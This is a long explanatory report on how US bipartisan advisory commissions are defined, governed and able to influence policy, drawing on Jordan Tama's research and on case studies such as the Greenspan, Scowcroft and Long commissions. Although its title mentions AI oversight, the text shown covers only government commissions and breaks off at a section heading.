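# When bipartisan advisory commissions change government policy, and whether they suit AI oversight

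## What is a bipartisan advisory commission?

A bipartisan advisory commission is a temporary panel, with members from both main political parties, that studies a problem for a government and recommends what to do about it. The members hold hearings, read documents, debate, publish a report and disband. Their recommendations aren't binding, so the president, the legislature or an agency decides whether to act on them. Well-known American examples include the Warren Commission, which investigated the assassination of President Kennedy, and the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. Journalists often call these bodies "blue-ribbon panels" because governments tend to appoint former senators, judges and cabinet secretaries to them.

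Most research on bipartisan advisory commissions concerns the US federal government. The royal commissions and public inquiries of Britain, Canada and Australia are similar, but they work under different laws and don't usually divide seats between parties, so the American findings may not fully apply to them.

### What counts as a commission

American law does not define the term, so people who study commissions write their own definitions. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), political scientist Jordan Tama defines a commission as a temporary panel of two or more people that Congress or the executive branch creates. At least one member must be a private citizen, the panel's only power must be to give informal advice, and it must be required to deliver a final report within four years.

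These tests exclude several bodies with similar names or jobs. Committees of legislators and task forces of serving officials fail because they include no private citizens, and the officials also work for the people they advise. A commission can include legislators alongside private citizens, as President Obama's 2010 fiscal commission did, with 12 of its 18 members from Congress. A regulatory commission, such as the Federal Communications Commission, fails because it is a permanent agency that writes and enforces binding rules. A standing advisory council, such as the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, only advises, but does so year after year. Tama also excludes the panels that drew up lists of military bases to close, because the president and Congress had to accept or reject each list whole, which gave those panels a formal power that ordinary commissions lack.

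The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a survey by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, defines the panels that Congress creates differently. It counts a commission as congressional if Congress establishes it as a temporary, independent body of several members, with an advisory or commemorative role, that reports to Congress. Members of Congress must also appoint at least some of its members. By that definition, Congress created 174 commissions from 1989 to 2025. That count is slightly too high for this report's purposes because it includes a base-closure panel and a number of commissions created to celebrate anniversaries.

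Neither definition mentions parties. Bipartisanship comes from how governments choose the members. Jacob Straus (2022) explains in *Designing Congressional Commissions* that Congress usually divides the appointments between majority and minority leaders. Less often, it limits how many members can belong to one party. A 1996 commission on veterans, for example, could have no more than seven of its 12 members from the same party. Exactly even splits are unusual. On a nine-member 2008 commission on the abolition of the slave trade, the Speaker of the House chose three members, and the Senate majority leader and the two minority leaders chose two each. So "bipartisan" often means that both parties are well represented, with one slightly ahead.

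### Who creates them

An executive commission is created by a president, a minister or an agency, and it can start quickly. In January 2004 the weapons inspector David Kay told Congress that he had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Within days, President George W. Bush set up a commission on intelligence failures under Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge. The creator also writes the terms of reference, and Democratic leaders complained that Bush had excluded the White House's handling of the intelligence.

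Congress creates a congressional commission by statute, and party leaders then appoint its members. Statutes have allowed from 15 days to 18 months for these appointments. The president also appoints members of some panels. Congressional leaders chose six of the eight members of the Commission on Wartime Contracting, for instance, and the president chose two.

A privately hosted commission has no government mandate. A think tank or foundation convenes it. In 2010, for example, the Bipartisan Policy Center in Washington convened a task force on the federal debt under the former Republican senator Pete Domenici and the economist Alice Rivlin. Members of a private commission may be as eminent as those of an official panel, but they have no legal right to government documents, and nobody in government has to receive their report. Tama's definition excludes private commissions.

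Commissions differ in what prompts them as well as in who creates them. Tama calls a panel a "crisis commission" if a government forms it after a disaster or scandal, and an "agenda commission" if the government forms it without such a shock, to advance a policy goal. Much of his statistical work relies on this distinction.

### A short history

Tama's magazine essay *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011) traces American commissions back to Theodore Roosevelt, the first president to make significant use of them. He appointed commissions on public lands, inland waterways, conservation and meat production. Congress followed only in 1947, when a Republican majority put former president Herbert Hoover in charge of a panel on shrinking the federal government. Hoover wrote in his memoirs that as president he had created commissions mainly to keep administration gadflies busy. The Hoover Commission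 ended up reorganising the government more than reducing it. In the 1960s presidents appointed commissions on the most heated subjects, including urban riots, and found that they couldn't control what the members wrote. Commissions became common in foreign and defence policy after 1983, when a panel under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, helped Ronald Reagan win congressional backing for the MX nuclear missile. Congress has since overtaken the White House in creating commissions. It created 29 of the 45 national security commissions that Tama counted from 1993 to 2011, many at the urging of centrist members who had given up on getting agreement through the ordinary committees. Congress may now be turning to commissions less often, since the Congressional Research Service lists 21 new congressional commissions for 1999 and 2000 but only two for 2023 and 2024.

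### The life of a commission

The 9/11 Commission is a good example, partly because it was better equipped than most. Its mandate, set by a law of November 2002, was to "examine and report upon the facts and causes relating to the terrorist attacks" and to recommend ways of preventing more. Some mandates are much more specific. When Congress created a commission on the 2008 financial crisis, it listed 22 factors for the members to investigate.

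The president then named the chair, and congressional leaders named the other nine members, for a total of five Republicans and five Democrats. On most congressional commissions, the members elect their own chair instead.

The statute usually sets a timetable. Congress created the Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission in 2003. Members had to be appointed within 60 days, and the commission had to hold its first meeting within 30 days of the appointment of a majority, report within 15 months of that meeting, and close within 60 days of the report. Straus warns that finding members, staff and an office can take six months or more. If the law sets a calendar date for the report, that delay leaves less time for the work.

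Commissions' budgets and staffs vary widely. The 9/11 Commission had more than $10 million and 75 to 80 full-time staff, while some commissions have a few hundred thousand dollars and almost no full-time staff. Most congressional commissions pay their members only travel and other expenses. Many borrow employees from federal agencies, which saves money but is awkward if the commission is investigating that agency. Congress barred a commission on human space flight accidents from borrowing anyone from NASA.

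To gather evidence, most commissions can hold hearings, and Congress commonly gives them a right to information from agencies, though it seldom provides a penalty for agencies that refuse. The 9/11 Commission could issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, but Straus found only 12 congressional commissions with that power between 1989 and 2021. Legislators worry about giving subpoena power to unelected private citizens. They have sometimes compromised, letting a gambling commission subpoena documents but not witnesses, and requiring the financial crisis panel to get consent for subpoenas from at least one minority-party appointee.

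The members did much of their arguing in private. They spent about 18 months on the investigation, and Slade Gorton, a Republican former senator on the panel, recalled that "the associations inside the group became more important than those outside". He and others did not write minority opinions because they thought dissent would weaken the report.

Most commission statutes have no rule about the final vote, so a simple majority is enough. Congress occasionally requires more. In 1997, it required 11 of 17 votes for any recommendation from a commission on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The 9/11 Commission didn't need a supermajority, but its members were unanimous. More than two-thirds of the national security panels that Tama studied were also unanimous.

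The commission published its report in July 2004 and closed the next month. Commissions normally disband within weeks of reporting, so by the time a government decides on their proposals, there may be no staff, budget or official body left to argue for them.

### What US law requires

The main statute on advisory bodies is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Congress passed it because advisory groups had multiplied and the public could not see what advice they gave or on what basis. The act covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or manages to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, report 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023. Only 3 percent of them were created by presidential directive. Many, such as the panels that review grant applications at the National Institutes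 of Health, are very different from a blue-ribbon commission.

A committee under the Act can't meet until a charter stating its mission is on file, and it generally expires after two years unless renewed. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view, but not necessarily by party. Its meetings and records are open to the public, although the head of the agency responsible for the committee can close a session by giving reasons in writing, for example to protect trade secrets, and the open-meeting rule doesn't cover preparatory work. A designated federal officer, a government official assigned to the committee, calls the meetings, approves the agenda and must attend. If the committee advises the president, the president must send Congress a written response within a year.

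Many advisory bodies are exempt from the Act. *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the Act's text in the U.S. Code, exempts committees made up wholly of federal employees, committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates, and any advisory committee of the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve. The director of national intelligence can claim an exemption on security grounds. *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), in the Code of Federal Regulations, also excludes panels that private organisations create and the executive branch neither manages nor controls, so a privately hosted commission is normally exempt.

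Congress can also exempt a commission it creates, as it did in 2007 with one on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. If the statute doesn't specify whether a commission is exempt, that may depend on which branch appointed most of the members and which branch receives the report. The exemptions matter because open meetings hinder the kind of private bargaining that Gorton described.

The Act has no procedure for dismissing members. Under most commission statutes, members serve for the life of the panel and the original appointer fills any vacancy. The general American rule, which the Supreme Court stated in *Ex parte Hennen* in 1839, is that whoever can appoint someone can also remove them, unless a law provides otherwise. A president can therefore dismiss the members of an executive commission, but has no obvious power to dismiss someone whom a congressional leader appointed. A president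 can also end an executive commission by rescinding the order that created it, but can't end a statutory commission this way.

### Adoption, implementation and influence

Adoption is a government's formal acceptance of a recommendation, in a law, an order or a stated policy. Implementation is carrying it out. The Robb-Silberman commission shows the difference. In March 2005 it made 74 proposals, one of which was to merge the FBI's intelligence, counterintelligence and counterterrorism divisions into a single national security service whose budget the new director of national intelligence would control. President Bush adopted the proposal by endorsing it, although the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, opposed it. Implementation took longer, and Bush's homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, met agency heads frequently over the following months to press them on proposals they were resisting.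 Within a year the FBI had a national security branch.

Even full implementation doesn't prove that a commission changed policy, because the government might have done the same thing anyway. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the commission, so Tama looks at whether officials were already considering the reform, who opposed it, and what the people involved said later. In the FBI case, the White House had not been considering an overhaul on that scale before the report. A Justice Department official told him that the FBI change and a parallel one at the department "wouldn't have happened but for the commission".

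This testimony comes from unnamed officials speaking two years or more after the event, and they may be wrong about what would have happened without the commission. Still, a senior FBI official agreed, and he or she had little reason to flatter the commission because the FBI had fought the change. The commission's influence is harder to isolate in some of that year's other reforms, such as new standards for intelligence analysis, because the new office of the director of national intelligence would presumably have written some standards anyway.

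Whether a commission is judged a success can also depend on when it is assessed. In January 2001 a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned of a direct attack on American soil, and the new Bush administration largely ignored its report. Anyone assessing the commission that August would have called it a failure. After the September attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman wrote a bill based on its main proposal, which became the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002.

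## How can a panel with no formal power change policy?

A commission can't pass a law, spend public money or give an order. When officials act on its report, they often do so because it helps them with a political problem they already had. *A Theory of Commission Influence* (Tama 2011) lists the reasons scholars have found for creating commissions, including getting ideas, building consensus, calming the public, heading off someone else's initiative, and getting around a gridlocked Congress or a resistant bureaucracy.

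A panel's report can change policy by giving parties that want a deal a single plan to agree on. It can also shield politicians from blame for an unpopular compromise, win votes for a contested programme, or strengthen one side of a dispute inside the government.

### Credibility and focal points

Major changes in American policy need the consent of many people. Party leaders have to agree, agencies resist losing authority, and significant bills usually need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Even when nearly everyone wants some reform, they may disagree about which one.

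Tama argues that commissions can break this kind of impasse because their independence, bipartisanship and members' stature give them political credibility. If prominent Republicans and Democrats sign a report together, other politicians can infer that the proposal is sensible and that both parties could accept it. He thinks this credibility matters more than the members' technical knowledge. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2012), he tests a rival hypothesis that panels with more expertise have more influence.

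A credible proposal can become what game theorists call a focal point, an option that stands out, so that parties who want some agreement can settle on it. According to *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, an article based on the same research, a focal point is often necessary even after a crisis has created demand for change.

For example, after attacks on American embassies in the early 1980s, State Department officials were under pressure to improve security but couldn't agree on how. In Tama's account, the Inman Panel, appointed by the secretary of state, gave them a plan to unite around, and the department reorganised its security operations.

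### A bargaining example

Suppose two parties are negotiating over a reform. Each has a favourite plan, and a commission then proposes a third. The table below shows how much each party values each outcome, using invented numbers.

| Outcome | Value to party 1 | Value to party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 1 |
| Plan B | 1 | 3 |
| Plan C (the commission's) | 2 | 2 |
| Deadlock | 0 | 0 |

Both parties prefer any of the plans to deadlock. But party 1 holds out for A and party 2 holds out for B, each hoping that the other will give in, so nothing passes. Each plan is worth 4 to the two parties combined, so plan C creates no extra value, but it lets them agree without either giving in to the other. Each can take 2 now or keep holding out and risk getting 0, so C ends the deadlock.

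We can add a president who must sign any plan and who values each of the three at 2. If the president values the status quo at 2.5, C fails, even though both parties support it. If a crisis cuts that value to 1, the president signs and C passes, although the commission's proposal hasn't changed.

So a commission can resolve disagreement about how to change, but it can't by itself overcome a decision-maker who prefers no change. The example leaves out that a damning report might make the status quo harder to defend. Opponents of the American deployment in Lebanon tried to use a report this way in 1983.

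### Why members can agree

A panel that splits along party lines doesn't give anyone a focal point, because it repeats the disagreement it was supposed to settle. But most of the national security panels Tama studied were unanimous, even as Congress became more polarised.

Privacy is part of the reason, because it lets members explore a concession without first having to defend it to their party. Members also spend dozens of hours together, whereas members of congressional committees, as Tama notes, rarely deliberate or socialise together. A chair can use that time to postpone the argument over what to do. Brent Scowcroft told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that his 1983 panel on nuclear missiles first went over the history of American and Soviet forces, arms control and earlier attempts to solve the problem, because its members knew very different amounts about the subject.

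The other reason is that many members have no political career left to protect. James Baker, a former secretary of state who co-chaired the Iraq Study Group, told Tama that it helps to appoint "has-beens" because "they have no political ax to grind". A serving legislator can win publicity by breaking ranks, and can influence policy in other ways if a committee's report fails. A retired official on a commission gains little from dissent and knows that a unanimous report will carry more weight. Sitting politicians who join a commission still face partisan pressure, which helps explain why President Obama's fiscal commission, which included 12 members of Congress, divided.

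### Political cover: the Greenspan Commission

In the early 1980s Social Security, the American public pension system, was running out of money. By 1982 the retirement trust fund had fallen to a third of its 1975 peak, according to the economist Rudolph Penner's congressional testimony, *The Greenspan Commission and the Social Security Reforms of 1983*. Penner calls this an artificial crisis in one sense, because the government could have paid benefits out of general taxation. But that would have broken the link between workers' contributions and their pensions, and politicians didn't want to change the system so fundamentally.

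In 1981 President Reagan tried to act alone. He proposed benefit cuts that would have reduced the pension of someone retiring at 62 by more than 30 percent, and he found no allies. That September he created a 15-member commission under Alan Greenspan, an economist who later chaired the Federal Reserve. It was due to report after the 1982 congressional elections. The president and the leaders of the House and Senate each chose five members, no more than three from their own party, according to the Cato Institute's *Another Fiscal Commission Model?*. Seven of the 15 were sitting members of Congress, and the others included the head of the main union federation and the president of the National Association of Manufacturers.

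The commission met nine times in 1982, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Social Security Reform*. The members agreed on the size of the shortfall but not on how to close it, because Democrats opposed benefit cuts and Republicans opposed higher payroll taxes. The commission asked for another month and got two weeks.

Early in January 1983 one of the Republican members, Senator Robert Dole, hinted in a newspaper article that tax increases might be part of the answer. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic member, saw an opening, and nine people began to negotiate in private. Five belonged to the commission: Greenspan, Dole, Moynihan, the Republican congressman Barber Conable, and Robert Ball, a former head of the Social Security system who describes the talks in *Restoring Financial Stability to Social Security*. The other four were White House officials led by James Baker,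 Reagan's chief of staff. They reached a deal on January 15, spent the afternoon telephoning people whose support they needed, and took it to the full commission an hour or two before its authority expired. The commission approved it by 12 votes to 3.

Penner's figures show that the deal split the burden evenly between benefit cuts and tax increases. Delaying a cost-of-living increase by six months saved $40 billion over the rest of the decade, and bringing forward a scheduled tax increase raised another $40 billion. A further $30 billion came from taxing half the benefits of better-off pensioners, which Democrats could call a tax increase and Republicans could call a benefit cut.

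Reagan and the Democratic Speaker of the House, Tip O'Neill, endorsed the package immediately. They had quietly agreed before the commission was formed that neither would attack its proposals. This agreement gave them political cover, since each could accept something his own supporters hated, knowing that the other wouldn't exploit it at the next election. Reagan signed the resulting law on April 20, 1983.

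Ball later rejected the idea that the commission had succeeded. In *The Greenspan Commission*, he recounts how the panel deadlocked and he and Baker worked out concessions that O'Neill and Reagan could accept. He thought treating the commission as a model "would be laughable if it were not so dangerous". Ball's editor, Thomas Bethell (2009), credits a "rump group" rather than the commission in *Beware of Commissions Bearing Gifts*. Eric Kingson, a commission staff member, also writes in *Two Commissions* that the core of the bargain was reached outside the panel, although he thinks the commission helped set the stage. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Myth and Reality of the Safety Net* (2014), Greenspan himself said the compromise would have been impossible without the agreement between Reagan and O'Neill.

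This rival account is right about who made the bargain. The full commission failed to find a compromise, and a small group acting for the party leaders worked out the final terms. In a passage reproduced by Claremont McKenna College, Philip Wallach stresses that the group was small enough to keep its talks secret and that it left out the hardliners on both sides.

In his own essay, Ball still credits the full commission with settling the size of the problem, examining many possible solutions and ruling out radical ones. Five of the nine negotiators were members, and the negotiators could tell from the panel's membership whom they had to satisfy. Ball checked concessions with two other members, the union leader Lane Kirkland and Claude Pepper, the leading advocate for the elderly in Congress. The deal reached Congress as the recommendation of a bipartisan commission rather than as a private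 arrangement between the White House and the Speaker. Ball also had a reason to play down the panel, because he was trying to persuade Democrats not to accept another one.

Penner concludes that the commission wasn't enough to produce the deal but may have been necessary, which fits the evidence. The commission couldn't have succeeded if either leader had opposed the result, and no one can know whether the leaders could have reached the same deal without it.

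Congress also went further than the commission. On the House floor, the Texas Democrat J. J. Pickle won an amendment that gradually raised the normal retirement age from 65 to 67. Penner thinks the amendment did more for the system's finances than any single recommendation of the commission. Altman, Bernstein and colleagues (2009), in *Statement of Staff to the 1981-83 National Commission on Social Security Reform*, cite it to defend ordinary lawmaking. Most of them had worked for the commission, and they attribute part of its success to its wide range of members, from business and labour to advocates for women and the elderly.

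### Votes for a contested programme: the Scowcroft Commission

The MX was a land-based nuclear missile with ten warheads. Its supporters had struggled for years to find a way to base it so that it would survive a Soviet attack. In November 1982 Reagan proposed placing the missiles in silos so close together that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy those arriving behind them. Critics mocked the plan, and on December 7 the House voted 245 to 176 against funding the missile's production.

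Reagan responded by appointing a commission under Scowcroft. Its members and senior counsellors included four former secretaries of defence and two former secretaries of state, from administrations of both parties. They held 31 meetings and heard from 203 experts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artful Compromise on Missiles* (1983).

The government already had plenty of expert advice on the MX, though. Steven Miller, a Harvard security scholar, pointed out at the time in *The Politics of Saving the MX* that the Defense Department had produced thousands of pages on the missile. Congress's technology office and two panels chaired by the physicist Charles Townes had also studied how to base it. After all of them had looked for a technical answer, the Scowcroft Commission looked for a political one. By Miller's count, at least 30 House members had to change their votes, and there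 was no chance that Reagan would give up the missile. Scowcroft told WGBH that the commission consulted influential members of Congress early so that they would feel involved.

The unanimous report, published in April 1983, had three main proposals, which the members described as inseparable:

- The United States should put 100 MX missiles in existing silos.
- It should start developing a small missile with a single warhead.
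- It should pursue arms control agreements that limited warheads rather than launchers.

Supporters of the MX got their missile, advocates of a small missile, soon known as "Midgetman", got a development programme, and supporters of arms control got a commitment to negotiate.

Miller found nothing new in the commission's arguments for the MX. He observed that the missiles would be nearly as vulnerable in the old silos as the ones they replaced, and that the commission had mainly answered the vulnerability problem by calling it exaggerated. But Congress changed its position. The House approved the funds by 239 to 186 on May 24 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*), and the Senate approved them too. In July Reagan asked House members for their votes again, presenting the programme as the commission's bipartisan recommendations (*Letter to Members of the House of Representatives*, 1983).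 An attempt to remove the money failed the next day by 207 to 220 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 248*).

The House that took office between the December and May votes had more Democrats than the old one, so a friendlier membership doesn't explain the reversal. At least one prominent opponent also changed sides. Time's *Dense Pack Gets Blasted* reported that Norman Dicks, a Democrat from Washington state, helped round up votes against production in December 1982. By 1985 he was voting for MX funds, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

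This is good evidence for Tama's view that political credibility counts for more than expertise, but it isn't conclusive. The commission offered legislators real concessions as well as the endorsement of well-known people. Some legislators may have voted to get the small missile and arms control, and might have accepted the same bargain directly from Reagan. Because the concessions and endorsements came together, we can't tell from the votes how much each contributed.

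The support was also conditional. Newspaper clippings held by the Reagan Library (2024) report that 18 Republican senators wrote to Reagan on May 26 that their votes for flight-testing didn't mean they agreed on the need for 100 missiles. Les Aspin, a Wisconsin Democrat who had backed the compromise, later told WGBH that the administration hadn't kept its side of the bargain wholeheartedly, which he blamed on turnover among the officials who make such arrangements. By March 1985 the House majority for building 21 more missiles had narrowed to 217 to 210, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210*. According to Zwart (2012), the programme eventually shrank to 50 missiles, half the number the commission had recommended.

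During the July 1983 debate, one senator worried that commission reports "may pretty much lock us into" whatever their members decide (Congressional Record, 1983). The MX report won Reagan a majority, but Congress could still change its mind and cut the programme.

### Support in an internal dispute: the Long Commission

On October 23, 1983, a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen at a Marine barracks in Beirut, where they were part of an international peacekeeping force. The Reagan administration was already divided over the mission. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to bring the Marines home, but Reagan agreed with Secretary of State George Shultz that they should stay.

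Two weeks after the bombing, Weinberger appointed a commission under a retired admiral, Robert Long. Four of its five members were serving or retired senior officers (Long Commission, 1983), so unlike Greenspan's and Scowcroft's panels, it drew its authority from military experience rather than a balance of parties.

The commission's mandate didn't cover whether the Marines should be in Lebanon at all. Even so, its *Conclusions and Recommendations* cited an "urgent need" to reassess how the United States was pursuing its goals there. Weinberger was already pressing the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign policy decisions, to re-examine the alternatives, and the members advised him to "continue to urge" it to do so.

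Tama believes that the report hastened the withdrawal. In a reply to reviewers of his book, he cites former Reagan officials who recalled that the report strengthened Weinberger's position in the internal debate (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, 2012).

Historical records released since then support only part of this account. Using declassified documents, diaries and memoirs, Evans and Potter (2019), in *When Do Leaders Change Course?*, confirm that Weinberger used the report to argue for withdrawal and that critics in Congress seized on it. Public approval of Reagan's handling of Lebanon fell by ten points in four weeks, to 33 percent. But Evans and Potter find that none of this changed Reagan's mind. At a news conference on December 27, he took the blame for the attack and defended the mission. He "wholeheartedly" agreed with one of the report's conclusions,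 that American forces were poorly equipped to deal with state-supported terrorism (Reagan 1983), but that conclusion didn't require him to withdraw them.

In late January Reagan did ask for a timetable for reducing the force, and on February 1 he approved in principle a plan to replace the Marines with a smaller unit. Evans and Potter interpret this mainly as an effort to stop Congress from imposing a deadline. Within days, militias overran much of Beirut, and the Lebanese army, which the Marines were there to support, collapsed. On February 7 Vice President George H. W. Bush told Reagan that everyone except the State Department favoured withdrawal, and Reagan gave in.

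Pugh (2012) takes a position between the two. He argues that the Long report, a congressional inquiry and a failed air raid focused the discontent that led the administration to plan an early withdrawal, but that the army collapsed before the plans could be carried out. His account seems the most plausible. The commission gave Weinberger and his allies in Congress a better argument and probably added to the pressure for a plan, but there is little evidence that it changed the president's decision. Officials' memories help show who relied on the report, but documents from the time are better evidence of when Reagan changed his mind.

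In terms of the bargaining example, Reagan still preferred the status quo to the alternative after reading the report. The loss of the army his strategy depended on later changed that preference.

### Why a proposal needs a champion

A commission can't introduce a bill, count votes or overrule an agency. Someone in power has to do these things, often after the panel has closed. Glenn Hastedt, a reviewer in Holsti and colleagues, asked whether a proposal needs a champion inside the government, and Tama clearly said it does.

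A commission may have a champion in government from the start. Weinberger wanted to leave Lebanon before he appointed the Long Commission. In the Social Security case, Dole sat on the commission and chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill. Penner writes that Dole used an informal rule to speed up the debate. Anyone who opposed the recommendations had to offer their own solution, which made the commission's plan the default and simple opposition harder.

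Aspin did similar work for the MX in the House. A Pentagon source told the Los Angeles Times that Aspin "carried a good bloc of people with him". As a Democrat, he could reach colleagues who wouldn't have listened to Weinberger.

A champion can also appear after the report, as Senator Lieberman did for the Hart-Rudman Commission. The September 11 attacks gave him a reason to act, and he could take a plan from the report. Tama therefore advises commissions to cultivate champions in both Congress and the executive branch. Members can make sure that someone in office knows the proposal well enough to use it whenever a crisis comes.

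### Do commissions invent their ideas?

Commissions mostly change policy by building support for existing ideas. In his reply to Holsti and colleagues, Tama says that other officials or experts had already proposed most of the recommendations he studied. He says commissions place a "veneer of bipartisan credibility" over such ideas. For example, people had discussed creating a director of national intelligence since at least 1971, but the idea gained political momentum only when the 9/11 Commission endorsed it.

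Commissions sometimes propose new ideas. Tama considers Hart-Rudman's homeland security agency an original proposal, and Hastedt notes that a staff member came up with the idea of a professional diplomatic security service. More often, commissions combine existing ideas in a new way. Deeper arms control, a small missile and the MX all had supporters before 1983, and the Scowcroft Commission made each depend on the others. The Social Security negotiators likewise relied heavily on adjustments to existing rules, such as bringing forward tax increases that Congress had already scheduled.

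If commissions mainly lend credibility, they can lend it to weak ideas as well as good ones. Miller admired the Scowcroft Commission's political skill but thought it had given opponents of the MX missile no good reason to change their minds.

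## Which conditions predict that recommendations are adopted?

Many commissions with eminent members and unanimous reports have changed nothing, so something else must explain why governments act on some reports and not others. In 1975 the political scientist Thomas Wolanin traced the American government's response to 99 commissions. He found that Congress or the executive branch acted on an important recommendation from about half of them, according to Tama. But nobody had tested competing explanations for the difference while controlling for other factors.

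Tama tried to identify which conditions predict adoption, using all 51 American commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. He predicted that commissions would have more influence if they followed a crisis, if the executive branch created them, or if they had a narrow mandate.

### How Tama measured influence

Tama interviewed 209 people, including commissioners, their staff and officials responsible for the subjects the commissions had studied. He measured each commission's influence by checking whether the government had adopted its main proposals, wholly or partly, within two years, and by asking interviewees to rate its impact on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large).

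The 9/11 Commission got the highest rating, 4.61, and a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces got the lowest, 1.33. The median was 2.95, close to the middle of the scale.

In *How a January 6 Commission Can Succeed* (Just Security, 2021), an article for general readers, Tama writes that governments adopt about half of the most important recommendations from unanimous commissions and about a third from commissions with dissents. Roughly two-thirds of commissions are unanimous, which implies an overall rate of around 44 percent. That is higher than a good baseball hitter's average of about three hits in ten, although Sidney Drell, who served on many panels, told Tama that commissions have worse batting averages than good hitters.

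A high adoption rate doesn't show that the proposals were ambitious or that anyone carried them out properly. Tama measured adoption because implementation usually happens long after a commission has closed. He also thinks persuading a government to adopt a proposal is an achievement for a body that can only advise. Erik Dahl, one of the reviewers in Holsti and colleagues, thought this standard "rather low" but reasonable.

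### Crisis

A crisis was the most important condition in Tama's study. *Recipe for Success* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), summarises his results. The government carried out about half of the recommendations from executive commissions created after a crisis, and fully adopted about 31 percent of those from commissions created without one. This difference may overstate the effect of a crisis, because the higher figure covers only executive commissions and the two figures may not use the same standard.

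A crisis makes the status quo less attractive. Without one, interest groups and agencies defending their territory can usually block a reform. Tama notes that commissions formed to deflect political pressure tend to produce more change than those formed to change policy.

The Hart-Rudman Commission provides some of the best evidence. President Bush and Vice President Cheney declined to be briefed on its recommendations, but after the September 11 attacks Congress created the homeland security department the commission had proposed. A congressional aide told Tama, "If the commission hadn't existed, the department wouldn't exist." The commission's members and report were the same before and after the attacks, so they can't explain why its reception changed.

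Crises create different kinds of pressure, though. In Holsti and colleagues, Hastedt distinguishes terrorist attacks from the Iraq War, which divided Americans rather than uniting them. Tama's definition of a crisis covers any disaster or scandal, so it doesn't distinguish shocks that make both parties want reform from those that make them blame each other.

### Executive creation

Tama also found that executive commissions had more influence than congressional ones. Congress may take so long to appoint members that interest in reform fades. Executive commissions also tend to be smaller and less politically divided, which makes agreement easier.

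He illustrates the difference with two commissions that followed al-Qaeda's bombing of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in August 1998. The executive branch created the Crowe Panel to investigate the bombings. Its report led to more money for embassy security, although Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had a mixed response to its recommendations. Congress created the National Commission on Terrorism, chaired by Paul Bremer, which reported in 2000. The government adopted none of the commission's main proposals in the next year and a half.

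Both panels responded to the same crisis, but the Crowe Panel also had a much narrower subject, so the comparison can't show whether the Crowe Panel did better because of who created it or because of its narrower mandate.

Executive commissions may also do better because their creators already want what they recommend. According to *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, the reforms that commissions inspire often centralise policymaking, which makes commissions useful to presidents who want more control over agencies. Similarly, Weinberger already wanted US forces out of Lebanon when he appointed the Long Commission. If this is common, part of executive commissions' apparent advantage comes from starting with a powerful supporter. Statistical tests can't easily control for what a president privately wanted.

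The Aspin-Brown Commission, which examined the intelligence agencies in 1995 and 1996, is hard to classify as executive or congressional. Congress created it, but the executive branch mainly guided it, according to Loch Johnson, another reviewer in Holsti and colleagues. The 9/11 Commission was congressional and had a broad mandate, yet it got the highest rating of all, so a commission needs neither executive creation nor a narrow mandate to rate highly.

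### A narrow mandate

Commissions with narrow mandates had more influence than those with broad ones. Members can agree more easily on a small subject and concentrate their lobbying on fewer proposals. Fewer people also have to approve their recommendations. A proposal on embassy security mainly concerns the State Department and the legislators who fund it, while a new counterterrorism strategy affects many agencies and congressional committees.

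But Tama warns in Just Security that some narrow commissions look only at one agency's failings and overlook the root causes of a crisis. He therefore recommended a broad mandate for a proposed commission on the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol, even though that would make its recommendations harder to adopt.

The Crowe Panel shows why the adoption rate can be misleading, since the panel could succeed at its own task without doing much about the larger danger of terrorism. Tama counts it as a success because of the improvements in embassy security, but Dahl notes the 9/11 Commission's later view that neither the embassy bombings nor the panel had changed how Americans saw the terrorist threat.

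### Speed, unanimity and stature

The evidence for the remaining conditions comes more from case studies and simple comparisons. Speed matters because public attention moves on, and Tama gives it as one of the main reasons executive commissions succeed. Tama's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion* (Good Authority, 2021) reports that an independent investigation of the 2012 attack on the American mission in Benghazi, Libya, took only three months. Mark Montgomery, the executive director of a recent commission on cybersecurity, told FDD that a "shocking number" of panels spend 12 to 18 months on preparatory work that should take two.

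Adoption is about 17 percentage points higher when a commission is unanimous, a difference nearly as large as the one for crises. A dissent makes it less clear that both parties can accept a proposal, and gives opponents an argument made by one of the commission's own members.

However, unanimity may not cause all of this difference. Commission members and Congress both agree more easily on less controversial subjects. Members can also reach unanimity by leaving out proposals that some of them oppose. Samantha Ravich, a member of the cybersecurity commission, told FDD that when members couldn't agree on an issue, they considered whether including it was worth a minority view that critics could exploit. Such choices may raise a commission's adoption rate by making its report less ambitious.

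Tama's results suggest that commissioners' political credibility predicts adoption better than their expertise does. He therefore recommends appointing prominent Republicans and Democrats who no longer hold office.

The cybersecurity commission complicates this advice. It included four serving members of Congress, and its staff thought having subcommittee chairs on the panel made a big difference. Serving legislators, unlike retired ones, can introduce a commission's proposals themselves. They are probably most useful when the parties haven't yet taken opposing positions, as with cybersecurity, and riskiest on subjects such as taxes and public spending.

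### Advocacy and a few main proposals

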